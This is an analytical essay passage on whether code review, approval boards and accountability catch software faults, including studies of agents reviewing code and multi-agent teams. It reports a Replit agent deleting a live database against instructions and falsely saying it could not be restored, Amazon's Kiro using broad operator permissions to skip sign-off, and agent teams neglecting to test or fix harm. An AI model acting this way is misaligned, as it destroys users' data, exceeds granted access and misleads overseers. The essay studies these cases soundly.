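In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they reviewed code, and 44% put finding defects first. They then sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Of these, 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 suggested improvements such as more readable code. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and five comments concerned security.

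Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they may have missed faults that a reviewer pointed out once and the author fixed without replying. But *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported almost the same figure from Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain.

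Their title claims more than this figure can support. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out, the share of comments that mention faults does not show what share of the faults reviewers find. Suppose the shop's reviewers write 300 comments in a month, and 45 of them (15%) each identify a different fault. The reviewers caught 90% of the faults if the code had 50, but only 10% if it had 450.

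The same blog post cites older books that are much more favourable to review. According to one, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day, provided she reads fewer than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. That would limit her to about 300 lines a day at full effectiveness, and an agent can write that many in a few minutes.

Both Microsoft studies suggest that reviewers give more useful feedback when they know the code. Code authors found 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when she had never seen that part of the code before, and about 67% by her third review of it. Comments were also less useful in reviews of 20 or more files. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, and one described such reviewers as "more likely to find subtle defects". These are authors' and reviewers'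 opinions, but they fit the common-sense view that people need to understand code to find its faults.

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) instead compared faults after release across components of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images and scientific data. Components tended to have more faults if people had reviewed fewer of the changes, taken less part in the reviews, or known less about the code. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* similarly found, in six releases of Qt and OpenStack, a system for running cloud computing, that modules were more likely to have faults after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

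These results are compatible with the Microsoft figures. Reviewers can write mostly about readability and still catch enough faults to make a difference over thousands of changes. Clearer code may also prevent later faults, because the next developer is less likely to misunderstand it. But the link in Qt could exist even if reviewers caught nothing, because a neglected component might get hurried reviews and have many faults for other reasons.

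Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, tested this by reanalysing the Qt data and adding Google's Chrome browser. Once they accounted for factors such as a component's size, earlier faults and number of contributors, knowing how people had reviewed it barely helped predict later faults. For one Qt release, they put the chance of a later fault at 42.3% for directories with two or more undiscussed changes and 5.6% for directories with none, which seems to strongly support discussing changes. For one Chrome release, however, the chance was 69.8% for the most-reviewed directories and 18.3% for the least-reviewed. The reviews presumably didn't cause those faults, since people change fault-prone code more often and so review it more often.

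The reanalysis doesn't show that review is useless either. In the combined Qt data, undiscussed changes were still directly linked to faults, and the link disappeared only when Krutauz and colleagues pooled Qt with Chrome. Chrome's developers had to review every change, so there was no unreviewed code for comparison. We can conclude that the amount of review activity predicts faults poorly, but we don't know how many more faults Chrome would have had without review.

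### Approval by people outside the team

Besides the review described so far, in which a colleague reads the code, many large companies have a change advisory board that decides whether a change may go live. Its members usually work outside the team that wrote the change and may judge it from a written summary. At the shop, this would be like asking a weekly meeting of managers to approve the order limit after another developer had reviewed it.

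DORA's 2019 research found that approval by an outside board or senior manager slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with a lower change failure rate. DORA's explanation is that teams facing slow approval save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. It recommends review by colleagues, backed by automated checks, which it says can also satisfy separation of duties. The board would then coordinate teams and make business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

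In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim put the case more strongly, calling outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). Their research compared companies that had already chosen their own approval processes, so it can't support a conclusion that strong. Johnston was writing for Kosli, which sells software for automating such controls.

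The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, studied more than a million changes that 23 firms made in 2019 (*Implementing Technology Change*, 2021). The boards at these firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected no changes all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless, because most changes are sound. If 4% of changes are faulty, a perfect board would approve 96%. Even the approval rate and the failure rate together don't show how well a board is doing, as these two invented boards illustrate:

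| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty changes among them | 78 | 40 |
| Changes rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty changes among those rejected | 40 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Approved changes that fail | 38 of 950 (4%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |
| Share of faulty changes caught | 51% | 5% |

Board A stops half of the faulty changes, while Board B does no better than rejecting changes at random. To tell the two boards apart, the regulator would need to know how many of the rejected changes were faulty, but the FCA doesn't report this.

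A board that rejects nothing for a year is harder to defend. It could still help if its questions lead teams to fix changes before the vote, or if people prepare more carefully because they expect questions. The FCA suggests that many boards act more like "flight control" than a check on quality. That could prevent the kind of fault that occurs when two teams change connected systems on the same night without knowing about each other's work. A colleague reading one team's code could easily miss the conflict.

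Comparisons of failure rates are also misleading when people apply more controls to riskier work. Major changes get more scrutiny than others and fail more often, which firms attribute to their complexity. Emergency changes go through a faster approval process, yet only 1.5% caused a new incident. This doesn't show that faster approval is safe because, as the FCA notes, an incident may already be open for the problem the change is meant to fix, so staff may not record a new one.

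The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Suppose a bank with old systems has a change failure rate of 6%, sets up a board and gets the rate down to 4%. Another bank has newer systems, no board and a failure rate of 4%. Anyone comparing the two would see no benefit from the board, although it prevented a third of the first bank's failures. This is plausible because, according to DORA's own guidance, companies often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals.

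The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had fewer incidents per change. This could mean that some formal controls help, though "governance" covers much more than boards and the sample was only 23 firms. The evidence that outside approval slows delivery is stronger than the evidence that it has no effect on faults, but there is no good evidence that approval boards improve quality.

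### People checking an agent's work

Code from an agent may be harder to check than a colleague's, because it often looks finished and the approver may never have thought through the problem. *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment published in October 2026, tested how well people find faults in such code when they know what it should do.

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. They could read and edit its code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent fault, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only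 basic functions.

Participants readily noticed the visible faults, but they left the silent fault in place in 43 of 71 cases, or 61%. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. Often the extra checks were the wrong ones, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

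Participants produced evidence of the silent fault in only 35 cases. In five of those, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. They recognised the fault in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways, making 28 in total.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The low rate among beginners is a problem for companies that use agents to let staff with less programming experience take on harder work, since those staff would be the least able to check the code.

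Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may just be due to practice.

A recent failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second result comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, people who approve agents' changes all day would tend to miss faults, because most of the changes they see will be fine.

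Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the fault after they found it, so the difference doesn't show that the shop would catch more faults by making reviewers slow down.

The experiment has other limits. The tasks were small, the researchers had planted the faults, and nothing serious depended on the outcome. One participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Participants were also approving code they had requested, so the results apply more to a developer checking her own agent's work than to a colleague reviewing it later. The researchers didn't test ways to improve people's checks.

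The success rate also varied between tasks, from 8% for the hardest silent fault to 75% for the easiest. If a review costs $200 and 2% of changes are faulty, then by the shop's break-even formula, review with an 8% catch rate pays only if an escaped fault costs more than $125,000 on average. With a 75% catch rate, the threshold is about $13,000. The shop therefore can't use one catch rate for every kind of fault.

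### Agents as reviewers

The fairest comparison would be to give people and agents the same changes, with known faults, and count how many each found. Researchers have more often compared the comments that people and agents leave in public projects, where the two groups may be reviewing different changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Over 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. People commented on a wider range of things, including whether they understood the change and how the author had tested it.

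Projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggested code changes, a significantly lower share than for people's suggestions. The ag

suggestions they adopted also increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people did. The number of comments an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of the value of its review. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong, since developers may ignore good advice from a tool that comments too much.

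An agent reviewer can also cause harm by objecting to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five language models and found that they often judged that correct code failed its requirements. A person who reads such an objection loses a few minutes, but another agent that acts on it automatically may change code that was already working.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, on 30 pull requests, 25 with defects and five without. GitHub's Copilot reviewed the code, and the models then responded to its comments. On the defective pull requests, the models did not do significantly better with Copilot's review than they did alone. On the clean ones, each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. The test used Copilot's default settings with no custom instructions, so a team that tells its reviewer what to look for might get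 better results.

Teams often ask an agent to review code that the same model wrote. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judged whether the new program behaved like the old one. Small differences between the two versions of Python can change a program's results without causing an error. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so a converted program that relied on the old behaviour may produce wrong totals.

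The models caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour that they had introduced, but results varied widely. One model missed all of its own, while the model that introduced the most caught every one. Some models correctly explained how division had changed but still concluded that the program would behave as before. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a reviewing agent has understood the code. A team would get better evidence by planting known faults in test changes and checking whether its reviewer finds them.

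Starting a new session is an easy way to improve a model's review of its own work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared a model that reviewed its work again in the same session with one that was given only the finished work in a new session. The new session gave clearly better results. A model with its earlier reasoning still in context tends to approve what that reasoning produced, so a team shouldn't count a second review in the same session as independent.

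A new session of the same model may still miss the same faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of findings they shared by the total number of different findings. Two reviews by the same model had an overlap of 52.2%. If each made 100 findings, they would share about 69, and the second would add about 31 new ones. But some of the new findings may be false alarms, and the overlap doesn't show how many faults both reviews missed.

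An agent could also assist a human reviewer instead of replacing her. This brought little benefit in the experiment with 29 professional developers, but nobody seems to have repeated it with today's models.

### What happens after the merge

Reversals and incidents would be the best test of whether approvals catch faults, but few researchers have linked them to how people or agents reviewed the change. Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) identifies bugs that developers later had to fix and reports that they had got past both human reviewers and automated tools. This shows that some bugs escape review, but the study can't measure how many bugs reviewers caught because it started with the ones that escaped. Qodo sells a code review tool and used it for the analysis.

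Public records of review are also too patchy to show whether approvals catch faults. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment, so researchers who compared this group with the rest could count code that someone had read carefully as unread.

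*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) measured the quality of the code itself by comparing open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that hadn't. After adoption, warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 35%. The study adjusted for the amount of code, so the increases don't just reflect larger projects.

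These increases suggest that whatever review the projects had didn't keep the code as simple as before. They don't show that more faults reached users, because many static-analysis warnings are harmless. In projects that already used AI editing tools, the rise in warnings wasn't statistically significant, and the code was already unusually complex two months before the first agent-written pull request. Agents may therefore be only part of the cause.

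The study by He and colleagues comes closest to showing what happens when people review less. At the customer-support company in the study, developers kept reversing about the same share of changes as human review declined. This is some evidence that the dropped reviews hadn't been catching many serious faults. But automated AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught faults that people would have found. Teams also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one, so the reversal rate misses some faults. Faros's bug figures don't separate reviewed code from unreviewed code, so they don't help answer the question.

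### Which approvals have evidence behind them

The evidence that review catches faults is strongest when the reviewer is a colleague who knows that part of the code, and mainly for small logic errors, forgotten corner cases and code that will be hard to maintain. It is weaker for security flaws and faults in the overall design, which reviewers at Microsoft seldom mentioned. The evidence comes from people reviewing code written by other people, mostly in changes small enough to understand. A team that wants the same benefit with agents' code would have to keep the changes small and choose reviewers who know the files.

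The developer who instructed the agent is good at catching faults that make a check fail, but automated checks could block those changes without her. Whether she catches silent faults, which pass the checks, depends on whether she tests the requirement that the agent got wrong. This supports Willison's rule that submitters should show that their changes work, as long as they test more than the obvious case.

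Agents reviewing code can read every change and can detect unintended changes in behaviour, but their reliability varies. One model may catch all of its own mistakes while another catches none, and either may object to correct code. The results so far justify using agents as an additional check, but not assuming that an agent can replace a reviewer who knows the code, at least until the team has tested that agent on known faults.

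Nobody has shown that an outside board reduces failures, except perhaps by stopping teams from making conflicting changes at the same time. There is also no direct evidence that an approval catches faults when the approver hasn't examined the change. Many of the silent approvals at the customer-support company may have been given this way.

None of these approvals reliably catches a missing requirement if nobody thought of it. The shop found this when its order limit turned away customers in a shared office.

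## Does being answerable change how people and agents behave?

Reviewers catch faults after someone has made them, but accountability might also prevent faults, because a developer who expects a colleague to question her code has a reason to look for problems before she submits it. Counting review comments misses this effect. Psychologists have studied how accountability affects people for decades, mostly outside software. They have found that expecting to answer for a decision makes some people think harder and others think mainly about protecting themselves.

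### When expecting questions improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that the effects depend heavily on the kind of accountability. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how the person reached the decision than in how it turned out. Tetlock said in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

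*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment that helps explain how being answerable changes people's behavior. People who know what their audience thinks, and haven't yet committed themselves, tend to adopt the audience's view because that takes the least effort. If they don't know the audience's view, they try to anticipate objections from several sides. If they have already taken a position, they spend most of their effort justifying it.

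All three could happen at the online shop. A developer who knows the product manager wants the order limit released by Friday may persuade herself that it is ready. If she knows she will have to explain it to an engineer from another team, she may test a few more cases. Once the limit is live and turning customers away, she may put more thought into justifying her decision than into looking for what she missed.

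Code review meets only some of the conditions under which being answerable helps. The developer knows from the start that someone will read her change, but she often knows the reviewer's preferences too, and the reviewer asks questions only after she has finished the code. A team could ask some of those questions earlier. For example, before the agent starts work, she could explain to a colleague how she will find out whether the limit treats customers fairly. The laboratory results suggest this would help, though the experiments didn't involve code.

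What people have to answer for also affects how they behave. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares holding intelligence analysts accountable for how carefully they worked (process accountability) with holding them accountable for whether they were right (outcome accountability).

Judging people by outcomes can be unfair, since even careful people get unlucky, and it encourages them to stay close to what everyone else is saying. People can also manipulate the outcomes they are judged by. Division managers at H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so some shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make growth look steady. A software team that answers only for its change failure rate could similarly fix a fault without recording it as a failure.

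Judging the process avoids some of this, but Tetlock and Mellers warn that the process can become a ritual, with people putting their effort into looking rigorous. Mandatory approval is mostly process accountability, and the silent approvals at the customer-support company may be an example of such a ritual. An error budget is mostly outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers recommend neither in its pure form, and a team that uses both can check each against the other. For example, if every change has a proper approval and failures are still rising, the approvals probably aren't preventing many of them.

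Accountability can make some decisions worse. In studies that Tetlock and Mellers cite, it made people avoid risks, stick with failing plans and pay attention to irrelevant details. The security manager who demands another check to protect herself behaves in much the same way.

### Answering for an automated adviser

Developers who check an agent's code face a similar problem to pilots who use automated aids. The aid is usually right, so it is easy to stop checking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much this matters. She had 80 students track a moving target on simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. She warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

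The aid gave no alert during six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed that advice an average of 3.92 times. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

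Distrusting the aid didn't prevent the students' errors either. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Telling developers that coding agents make mistakes may therefore do little to make them check the code.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would help, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a similar flight task with an imperfect aid. The researchers made some answerable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower things such as response speed. A comparison group didn't have to answer for anything. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events when the aid was silent and followed less of its bad advice.

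If this carries over to software, a developer who is accountable for whether her changes work should check an agent's code more carefully than one who is judged only on how many changes she merges, even though both have their names on their pull requests.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* supports the same conclusion. In its experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless the researchers had made them accountable.

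The result for professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline-style accountability demands on pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this afterwards by comparing pilots who already differed, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible.

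A plausible reason for the difference is that pilots already answer for their flying every working day, so a researcher's questions add little. Experienced developers may be similar. Putting another name on a change probably won't alter the behaviour of someone who already feels responsible for it, but it might affect someone who doesn't, if a colleague will ask about it.

### Why incident reviews avoid blame

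Expecting to be questioned can also lead people to hide things. Suppose the developer of the order limit had a test for customers on a shared network. It failed once but passed when she ran it again, so she merged the change. If she could lose a promotion by admitting this, she may tell the incident review only that all the checks passed. The team then adds a new test and leaves the unreliable one in place, where it can miss the next fault.

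The case for a blameless review is that the team needs the developer's information, which often nobody else has, more than it needs to punish her. A commentary on Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, similarly argues that in investigations after incidents, people who know what their audience expects give accounts "optimised for survival rather than truth". The commentary extends a psychological theory to these investigations and doesn't measure how much people hide in them.

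American aviation uses a version of this bargain. Pilots can report their own unintentional rule violations to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The regulator gives up some punishments to learn about near misses it might otherwise never hear of.

There is little direct evidence from software teams. Artinger and colleagues' experiment on defensive decisions is consistent with the theory, but the managers in it weren't reviewing software failures. A team can't judge a blameless policy by counting reported mistakes, because reports should rise if the policy works.

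Some engineers object that people may not take ownership if no one is blamed. If reviewers always attribute the fault to "the process," no particular person has to do anything differently. The flight experiments give this objection some support, since participants checked more when they expected to answer for their work. Developers might check less if they think a review will excuse whatever they did.

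A blameless review removes the punishment but keeps the duty to explain and repair. The developer still has to say why she reran the test, and someone has to fix it by a set date. These are consequences in Bovens's sense, and they fall on people who could avoid them by being more careful. The helpful conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review include an interested, well-informed audience but not a threat.

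That separation is unlikely to last if managers read incident reports before deciding on promotions. People will believe a promise not to punish them only if whoever sets their pay keeps it. The promise also needs limits. A team can forgive a developer who misjudged a test result and still discipline one who deleted the result to hide it.

### What carries over to agents

Little of this applies directly to a coding agent. It has no promotion to lose, and a lesson from a past failure carries over to a new session only if someone has written it into the agent's instructions, as Steinberger does. Taking away an agent's permissions limits the harm it can do, but there is no reason to think it deters the agent.

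A clear role might still make a difference, because people neglect problems for reasons other than a lack of fear. One reason is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which someone who would act if alone does nothing in a group because the problem seems to be someone else's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents behave this way.

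In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which one to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of those 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 people.

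In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent, all using the same model. The coding agents couldn't talk to one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

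To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents passed the problem to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing, and it had to support each finding with a quotation. Teams with Mythos Preview tested the complete program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed.

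Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This strongly supports diffusion of responsibility, though it doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours. The model used to read the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings.

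The explanation worked much less well on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. Teams rarely noticed the misinformation.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

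| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The manager made one of the eight coding agents the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file, including other agents' work. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested the whole program and fixed problems more often. The lead made almost no difference on the news task by itself, so the result doesn't show that naming an owner always works.

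The specification seems to have helped in another way. The project manager wrote the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and every coding agent received a copy. On the sepsis task, the specification barely changed how often the agents tested the program or noticed harm, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each agent more cautious in its own part. That would explain why the lead and the specification worked best together.

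In the group chat, agents could flag problems and the project manager settled disputes, but no agent had the specific job of making sure the finished system was safe. The group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but slightly lowered the score of Opus 4.6, an older model, so a company couldn't rely on it. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The paper doesn't explain why. It may be because each reviewer still saw only one agent's part and could ask for changes only there.

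In one arrangement, every coding agent was told it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw. In another, agents had to report concerns to the manager. Neither reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task. The agents did better when one of them had a clear role and the authority to carry it out.

Fear of consequences can't easily explain the safety lead's success, because nobody threatened it with any. The review arrangement was closer to accountability as Bovens defines it, since a reviewer could question an agent's work and send it back, but it helped less than a clear role did. With people, a clear role is hard to separate from the threat of blame, because naming someone as owner of the payment code tells her what to look after and also tells everyone else whom to blame. The agents' results suggest that a clear role can help a lot without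 that threat, though they don't show that consequences are useless for people.

A company that runs teams of agents can easily try this by giving one agent responsibility for the finished system and permission to fix any part of it. The company would still need a human owner to answer to customers when the software fails.

### How two companies assigned blame

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database and then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. An agent can give an explanation when asked, but the explanation can be wrong about what matters most to the customer.

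Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He didn't blame Lemkin, and he promised a refund and an investigation. The agent had disobeyed an instruction, and Replit treated this as a sign that controls were missing. The company began separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones, and it started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

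Amazon responded differently to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, in December 2025. According to a Financial Times story relayed in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

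Amazon disputes parts of this account. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the fault affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. After the interruption, it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

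The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed two people's approval to push changes, but was working with its operator's permissions, which gave it more access than expected. Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but objects that in this case an agent made it.

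"User error" also leaves out who gave the operator such broad access and why Kiro could use it to avoid the normal sign-off. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and tracked whether they did. If the company's inquiry stopped at the operator, that person would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amazon's public statement doesn't show whether the inquiry stopped there. The company says its teams review incidents together to learn from them, and its new safeguards address more than one person's mistake.

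Broad permissions are less dangerous when the engineer who holds them knows she will have to explain herself if she deletes a live system. An agent using her permissions may not hesitate as she would. After failures, Replit and Amazon both limited what an agent or its operator could do alone, which protects customers even if the agent has learned nothing.

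## Who bears the loss under contracts and law

A team can decide who approves a change and who explains a failure, but it can't decide alone who pays when a change causes harm. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company promised him a refund. Its terms of service the following month disclaimed responsibility for the accuracy of its AI's output and required users to cover losses Replit suffered because of how they used the platform.

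### What customers agree to

Replit's terms are fairly typical. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents, current as of February 2026, covering nine AI coding tools. Providers consistently give customers rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality. OpenAI's users own the output but must evaluate it, using human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

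Under these terms, the customer's responsibility doesn't shrink as the agent does more by itself. A developer who lets an agent build the whole order limit overnight has the same responsibility as one who accepts a single suggested line. Treude criticizes the terms for treating delegation to an agent as just another way of using a tool.

Some terms also include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Usually the customer indemnifies the provider, as at Replit, Cursor and JetBrains. OpenAI, by contrast, indemnifies business customers against some claims over output. It excludes customers who disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features, and anyone using a beta service. The mention of citation and filtering suggests that the indemnity is meant more for copied material than for ordinary bugs, so OpenAI probably wouldn't pay the online shop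 for orders the limit turned away.

Treude read published terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

### Terms that don't mention the approving agent

Farrag and Saber checked whether contracts like these match what coding agents now do. The September 2026 version of their study covers 18 policy documents, along with the instructions for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. At each event they looked for five things:

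- authority: who may act
- execution: who acted, and under whose identity
- verification: who must check the work, and whether anything forces them to
- consequence: whom the contract makes responsible for the output
- record: what evidence remains afterwards

The product documentation covered most of the nine events, but the contracts covered none of them in the sense a software team would mean. Where the word "assignment" appears, for example, it means transferring the agreement or a licence to someone else. Providers allocate responsibility for all output as a whole, so a customer can't use the contract to work out who should have caught a fault at review or merge.

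Farrag and Saber had planned to sort checks on a single scale, from enforced to advised. One product didn't fit, so they asked separately whether the work stops until it has been checked and whether a person does the checking.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check is done | GitHub's agent can't merge its own pull request, so a person must review and merge it | Cursor's agent approves pull requests below a risk limit |
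| Work can continue without the check | Claude Code's documentation advises users to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot reviews pull requests and points out problems |

Cursor's terms have no clause covering its approval agent, which weighs a pull request's risk, the customer's approval policy and the findings of other review agents. Clause 1.4 leaves the user with the duty to evaluate suggestions and all the risks of using them. Another clause covers code that runs automatically without review.

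A Cursor customer can delegate the evaluation and still be responsible for it, just as someone who hires an accountant still answers to the tax office for the return. But the platform stores the same kind of approval whether a person or the agent made the judgement. If the order limit fails, the shop can't use that approval to prove that anyone evaluated the code as clause 1.4 requires.

On 1 September 2026 GitHub followed Cursor, announcing that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve changes, although the option is off by default. GitHub tells individual users in its terms to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such instruction in the documents they searched that apply to GitHub's large business customers, who are the most likely to run many agents. Those customers may still have a duty under general law to check output.

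The study is limited to what companies publish, which may differ from what teams do, and it contains no case in which a missing record changed the outcome of a dispute. Other readers also refuted five of its original eight claims that something is absent from the documentation. One reader found, for instance, that Claude Code has a mode that by default blocks merging a pull request no human has approved. No one has yet refuted the finding that no document describes a record of the user's evaluation, but it is the same kind of claim, so it may also be wrong.

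### When an injured customer doesn't have to prove fault

The shop's contracts can't take away people's rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies first supply or put into service from that date. A correction in May closed a one-day gap in the original wording. Products already on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

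The directive counts software as a product, even if a company gives it away. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

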